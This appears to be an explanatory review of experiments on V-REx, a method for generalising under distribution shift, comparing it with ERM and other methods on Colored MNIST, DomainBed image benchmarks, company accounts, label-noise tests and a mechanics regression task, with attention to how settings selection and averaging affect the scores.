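The guarantees for linear models are little evidence of how deep networks trained on images will perform, so the case for using V-REx on those networks rests on experiments. Its best-known result is 68.7% on Colored MNIST. In another experiment in the same 2021 paper, V-REx scored 52.1% on a test of the same name, 0.1 percentage points above ERM. The two V-REx scores differ because of how researchers choose settings and average results, and the same choices affect most of the other comparisons.

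### Two scores on Colored MNIST

For the higher score, Krueger and colleagues used the original split, with the reversed environment as the only test:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

V-REx's score fell by less than 3 points from training to test, while ERM's fell by 70. The three invariance methods are hard to rank because V-REx leads IRM by 1.8 points, less than IRM's reported uncertainty of 2.5. All three results depend on settings tuned on the test environment, and the paper's table strikes through such results.

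The lower score comes from DomainBed, a suite for comparing methods under the same rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released it in 2020 and found that no method reliably outperformed ERM. Two features of the suite account for the fall from 68.7% to 52.1%.

For model selection, Krueger and colleagues followed DomainBed's most common rule, which picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. When colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, the colour rule is right on 85% of the held-out examples and the shape rule on 75%. The selection rule therefore favours runs in which the penalty was too weak to remove colour. Choosing the penalty weight β by average accuracy applies ERM's standard again and can undo the penalty's effect. Holding out a whole training environment would not help, because the colour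 rule is right at least 80% of the time in either one.

The other is averaging. In DomainBed each environment takes a turn as the test environment, and the score is the mean of the three results. The following table, calculated for illustration, shows what a model achieves if its yes-or-no answers are the best ones for the pooled training data:

| Colour agreement at test | Colour agreement in training | Agreement in the pool | Rule the model follows | Test accuracy |
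|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% and 90% | 85% | Colour | 10% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 50% | Shape | 75% |
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 45% | Shape | 75% |

The mean is 53.3%, close to ERM's 52.0%. Real networks fall slightly short of 75%. If V-REx matches the grey network's 73.0% in the two easier cases, its mean of 52.1% implies an accuracy of about 10% in the hard case, the same as the colour rule's. An accuracy of 68.7% in the hard case would have raised the mean to about 72%. Averaging therefore makes complete failure in the reversed environment look like a score near chance, but V-REx lost its advantage because of model selection.

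Krueger and colleagues accept the strict rule, since these methods are meant to work in unseen environments. A user with only the two original training environments would get the same validation scores as DomainBed. That user could instead compare models by the V-REx objective on held-out data, which favours the shape rule when β is above 40, but would have to choose β beforehand, using some knowledge of how far colour might shift.

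### Photographs and company accounts

V-REx and ERM also had similar scores on DomainBed's photographs and drawings. Krueger and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran V-REx only on the four data sets that needed the least computation, and took the other scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. One of these data sets, OfficeHome, has 65 kinds of everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

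| Data set | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Each score is an average over three ways of splitting the data into training and validation sets. The reported uncertainties for V-REx on the three image data sets are 0.5 or 0.6 points, and the largest gap between V-REx and ERM is 0.8 points, in ERM's favour. The two methods' averages over all four data sets differ by less than 0.03 points.

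This close agreement is hard to interpret because V-REx with β = 0 is ERM, and the selection rule can favour weak penalties. The scores therefore don't show whether the penalty failed to help or was too weak to have much effect.

An earlier pair of experiments suggests that tuning on test data can inflate a method's results. Krueger and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image network, with features pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. They chose batch size, learning rate and penalty weight by test accuracy on VLCS, where V-REx then beat ERM by 1.7 points (73.3% to 71.6%). With the same settings on PACS, and ten runs for each left-out domain, V-REx led by only 0.5 points (71.1% to 70.6%), and most of that lead came from the sketches. The data sets differ, so tuning may not explain the whole drop. Jigsaw, a method that also trains the network to reassemble shuffled picture pieces, matched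 V-REx on PACS at 71.1%.

The network and training procedure affected scores far more than the penalty did. ERM scored 15 points higher on PACS in DomainBed than in the AlexNet runs. V-REx and ERM were also less than a point apart in Xie and colleagues' runs on PACS.

Krueger and colleagues also tried V-REx on company accounts. The data cover several thousand listed companies from 2014 to 2018, with 37 financial indicators for each company, and the task is to predict whether a company's value will rise or fall in the following year. Each year is an environment. There are 20 ways to choose three years for training, one for validation and one for testing, and each is a separate task. The researchers decided when to stop training by testing the model on the validation year, which was new to it, so they didn't need to use the test year.

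| Method | Mean accuracy | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.6% | 47.6% | 66.2% |
| IRM | 55.3% | 45.9% | 67.5% |
| V-REx | 55.5% | 47.2% | 68.0% |

The differences in the mean are not statistically significant, since the reported uncertainties are 5 or 6 points. On individual tasks, V-REx and IRM sometimes did substantially better than ERM and sometimes substantially worse, but they hardly differed from each other. Much of the uncertainty probably reflects how hard the tasks are, which is the same for every method, so a statistical test on the differences within each task would have been more sensitive. With averages this close to chance, the indicators may also contain little stable information for any method to find.

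### Label noise as a test of the penalty

In 2024, Rui Qiao and Bryan Kian Hsiang Low asked in *Understanding Domain Generalization* when methods such as V-REx should outperform ERM. They proposed that one case is when labels are wrong, because wrong labels make ERM rely more on spurious features.

Suppose there are n training examples, a share η of the labels is flipped at random, and a spurious feature matches the original label in a share γ of the examples. A network large enough to fit every example has to memorise those that its features get wrong. If it relies on stable features that predict the original labels perfectly, it has to memorise the ηn flipped examples. If it relies on the spurious feature, the number is (1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η)n. The difference is

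(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)n,

which shrinks as the noise increases. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, a network without label noise has to memorise 10 examples if it relies on the spurious feature and none if it relies on the stable ones. With 25% of labels flipped, the numbers are 255 and 250, so the spurious feature costs only 5 more.

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and both memorising examples and using complex features require larger weights. Qiao and Low prove that, for linear classifiers with many more parameters than examples, a classifier using only spurious features has smaller weights than one using stable features if the extra weight the stable features need exceeds the weight saved by memorising fewer examples. In their simulations, label noise greatly increased ERM's errors on examples where the spurious feature misleads, and more data reduced these errors.

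V-REx can resist memorisation because of the negative weights in its gradient. Memorising an example lowers the risk only in that example's environment. If that risk falls far enough below the average, training pushes it up again, and Qiao and Low suggest that this undoes the memorisation. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise for 20,000 steps, four times as long as in their main runs. ERM and group DRO memorised the noisy labels, while V-REx and IRM with strong penalties memorised them much less. The penalty has little effect once a network has memorised its data, but a strong penalty applied early enough can apparently prevent this.

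Qiao and Low found little difference between ERM and V-REx on Colored MNIST when the labels were nearly clean, and a growing advantage for V-REx as label noise rose. There may be another reason for this besides memorisation. If colour follows the final label, as in the original design, predicting from colour is wrong on 15% of the pooled training data at every noise level, while predicting from shape is wrong wherever the label was flipped. Once more than 15% of labels are flipped, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and ERM would switch to it even with unlimited data.

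### Real pictures with added noise

Qiao and Low then tested the methods on real images, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, repeated this three times, and selected models using a small validation set from the test distribution. Selecting models this way should help V-REx, because they could choose a strong penalty whenever one improved the test results.

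They used Waterbirds, in which the background misleads, and CelebA, in which blond men are rare. In one version of each, every group (such as waterbirds on land) was its own environment. In the other, marked with a plus sign, there were two environments, and each rare group had a third of its pictures in one and two thirds in the other. The plus versions are closer to what V-REx was designed for, since the method sees only that a feature is more reliable in one environment. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

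| Data set | Labels flipped | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 0% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds+ | 10% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| CelebA | 0% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| CelebA | 10% | 63.1% | 63.0% | 60.2% |
| CelebA+ | 0% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| CelebA+ | 10% | 65.4% | 61.7% | 69.9% |

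V-REx beat ERM in five of the eight rows, with an average lead of 0.3 points. Its clearest successes were on the two plus versions with noisy labels, where it was the best of the five methods tested. This fits the theory, but the reported uncertainties for those results are as large as 2 points, and V-REx fell 3.2 points behind ERM on Waterbirds+ with clean labels.

That shortfall probably has to do with the search for settings. Since V-REx includes ERM as the case β = 0, a thorough search with test data should find a V-REx model about as good as the best ERM model. But V-REx has more settings to tune, and 20 random combinations cover them less well. Qiao and Low say their search may be far from complete, because their group DRO scores are well below those Sagawa and colleagues obtained.

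V-REx did worse on data sets whose environments are different kinds of pictures or different places. Qiao and Low flipped 10% or 25% of the training labels in PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, which contains images from four camera-trap locations in Beery and colleagues' collection. V-REx scored below group DRO in seven of the eight comparisons and averaged 1.1 points lower across all eight. It also scored below ERM, for example 73.5% against 74.5% on PACS with 25% noise and 60.6% against 62.2% on OfficeHome with 10% noise.

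On TerraIncognita with 10% noise, V-REx scored 48.3% and group DRO 51.8%, so allowing negative weights didn't help there. TerraIncognita tests models on new camera-trap locations, the kind of shift that motivates much of this research. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and doesn't use environments, did best across these data sets, with ERM close behind.

### Predicting the energy in a stretched material

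Most comparisons of V-REx involve classification. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) tested it on regression and selected the settings without any test data. They turned each MNIST digit into a square block of material with a stiffness of 1 in the background and s in the brightest parts of the digit. A simulation stretches the block in both directions. A network has to predict the change in strain energy, the energy that the material stores as it deforms, from the map of stiffnesses.

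The training environments had s = 100 and s = 90, each with 2,000 blocks for training and 500 for validation. At these values the digit is so much stiffer than its surroundings that it barely deforms, and changing s has little effect on the energy. The same is true of two test environments, with s = 75 and s = 50. In two harder test environments, with s = 25 and s = 10, the digit deforms too, which changes how the energy depends on the stiffnesses.

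Yuan and colleagues call the harder case a mechanism shift, but in the terms used here it is still covariate shift, because the same simulation computes the energy from the stiffness map in every environment. The simulation adds no noise, so a perfect predictor would have zero risk in every environment. Equal risks are compatible with the best possible prediction here, unlike in the example of pictures taken at dusk.

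For a third test, the researchers kept s at 100 but selected blocks to create a spurious correlation between strain energy and total stiffness. High total stiffness went with high energy in one training environment of 9,800 blocks, but the relation was reversed in another of 200 blocks. The test environments had either stronger reversed relations or blocks drawn without bias.

They repeated all the tests with blocks made from letters, and used two kinds of network: a plain multilayer network and LeNet, a small convolutional network. For each method, they chose the penalty weight with the lowest validation error in the training environments, averaged over three networks. They ruled out weights too small to have a visible effect on training, which kept V-REx from turning into ERM. They then trained 15 networks with different random starting points. The table gives the average root mean squared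 error of single LeNet networks:

| Test environment | ERM, digits | V-REx, digits | ERM, letters | V-REx, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 75 | 25.9 | 12.8 | 84.9 | 50.1 |
| s = 50 | 38.7 | 15.1 | 164.7 | 85.9 |
| s = 25 | 45.9 | 23.1 | 217.8 | 111.7 |
| s = 10 | 38.3 | 28.9 | 224.5 | 114.3 |
| Reversed relation | 11.4 | 11.5 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Strongly reversed relation | 11.3 | 11.4 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
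| No selection bias | 13.6 | 13.9 | 29.4 | 29.7 |

V-REx had a lower error than ERM for every change in stiffness, including with the plain network. However, the errors were still large for the letters. Always predicting the mean energy of the training data would give an error of about 85 at s = 50, the same as V-REx's, and about 99 at s = 25, lower than V-REx's. The penalty halved ERM's error in these environments but did not produce a useful model.

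The main figures in the paper are more favourable because Yuan and colleagues average the predictions of all 15 networks before measuring the error. For digits at s = 25, this gives an error of 7.7 for V-REx and 42.9 for ERM. Averaging helps V-REx much more, which suggests that its networks err in different directions while ERM's networks err in the same one. A user who trains a single network should expect the smaller gain in the table.

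Part of the gain comes from ordinary regularisation, meaning less overfitting to the training examples. V-REx lowered LeNet's validation error on the digits from 15.7 to 10.9, even though the validation data came from the training environments and involved no shift. IRM and inter-gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises differences between the environments' gradients, had similar effects on validation error. But V-REx's error fell by 61% at s = 50, compared with 31% on the validation data, so the penalty seems to have improved robustness as well.

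Selecting settings by validation error on the training environments can work when an active penalty lowers validation and test error together, as it did in the mechanics data. In Colored MNIST, removing the spurious feature raises the validation error, so this method rejects the models that would do well at test.

In the tests with the built-in spurious correlation, V-REx gave LeNet a slightly higher error than ERM in all six comparisons. It gave the plain network a lower error than ERM in all six, for example 26.9 against 30.4 for digits with the reversed relation. Yuan and colleagues found no method that was best throughout. IGA did best overall, but it requires the gradient of every environment's risk with respect to all the network's weights. The V-REx penalty requires only the risks themselves, so it takes the least computation of the three for large networks.

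### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

V-REx's large gains on Colored MNIST and near parity on photographs have two competing explanations. The method may be too weak or too hard to tune to help with real data, or the standard data sets may rarely contain the shift it targets.

V-REx trailed ERM on PACS and OfficeHome even when Qiao and Low chose its settings using pictures from the test domain. This counts against the method because it suggests that poor selection of settings is not the only obstacle. Choosing good settings would be harder without such pictures, and Krueger and colleagues describe the scheduling of the penalty as critically important to performance.

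The other explanation is that V-REx needs three conditions: the training environments must differ in how well a spurious feature predicts the label, ERM must use that feature, and the feature's relation to the label must weaken or reverse at test time. Colored MNIST meets all three by design, as does the marker test by Wang and colleagues, in which V-REx also did far better than ERM.

Qiao and Low doubt that their real data sets meet these conditions. In CelebA, gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair, and a network would then be unlikely to use gender as a shortcut. A pretrained network also needs less time to learn a task, so it has less time to memorise noisy labels. Qiao and Low observed little memorisation on Waterbirds even with ERM.

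The training environments may also be too similar. The background is misleading in about 3.4% of the pictures in one Waterbirds+ environment and 6.6% in the other, according to the group sizes that Qiao and Low report. They put the difference at less than 2 points, but these sizes imply about 3. A model that classifies by the background alone would have those error rates, with a variance of 0.00025. A model that ignores the background and is wrong on 10% of the pictures in both environments would have a lower V-REx objective only if β were above about 200. The equivalent threshold in Colored MNIST is 40.

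Sampling noise could hide a difference this small. With 32 pictures from each environment in a batch, it would add about 0.0007 to the estimated variance, nearly three times the true value. In CelebA+, blond men make up 0.6% of one environment and 1.1% of the other, so if a model fails on exactly those pictures, the variance of its loss between environments is about 30 times smaller than in Waterbirds+. Chen and colleagues' experiments with more similar training environments in Colored MNIST support this explanation.

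For data sets such as PACS, Qiao and Low argue that a spurious pattern from the training domains is unlikely to be present in a new domain. For instance, a link between backgrounds and labels in photographs cannot cause a model to mislabel sketches that have no background. They also suggest that when several domains each have their own spurious patterns, learning all those patterns may be harder than learning the stable features, so ERM would learn the stable features anyway. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it directly.

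The domains in PACS also seem to differ in difficulty. In the AlexNet runs, ERM correctly classified 89% of photographs but only 58% of sketches when each was the left-out domain. If the risks also differ this way in training, some of the variance that V-REx penalises does not come from spurious features, and making the risks more equal could make the model worse on the easier domains.

Neither explanation fully fits the mechanics study. V-REx's gains there came from changes in stiffness, with no deliberately added spurious feature. When Yuan and colleagues did add one, V-REx brought LeNet no benefit, even though the training environments were very different: the relation between total stiffness and energy was positive in one and negative in the other. But ERM had left little to correct, since its error for digits without selection bias was 13.6, while the standard deviation of the energies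 was 47.6. A network that can work out the energy from the stiffness map gains little from a shortcut, and V-REx helped only the plain network, which predicted less accurately.
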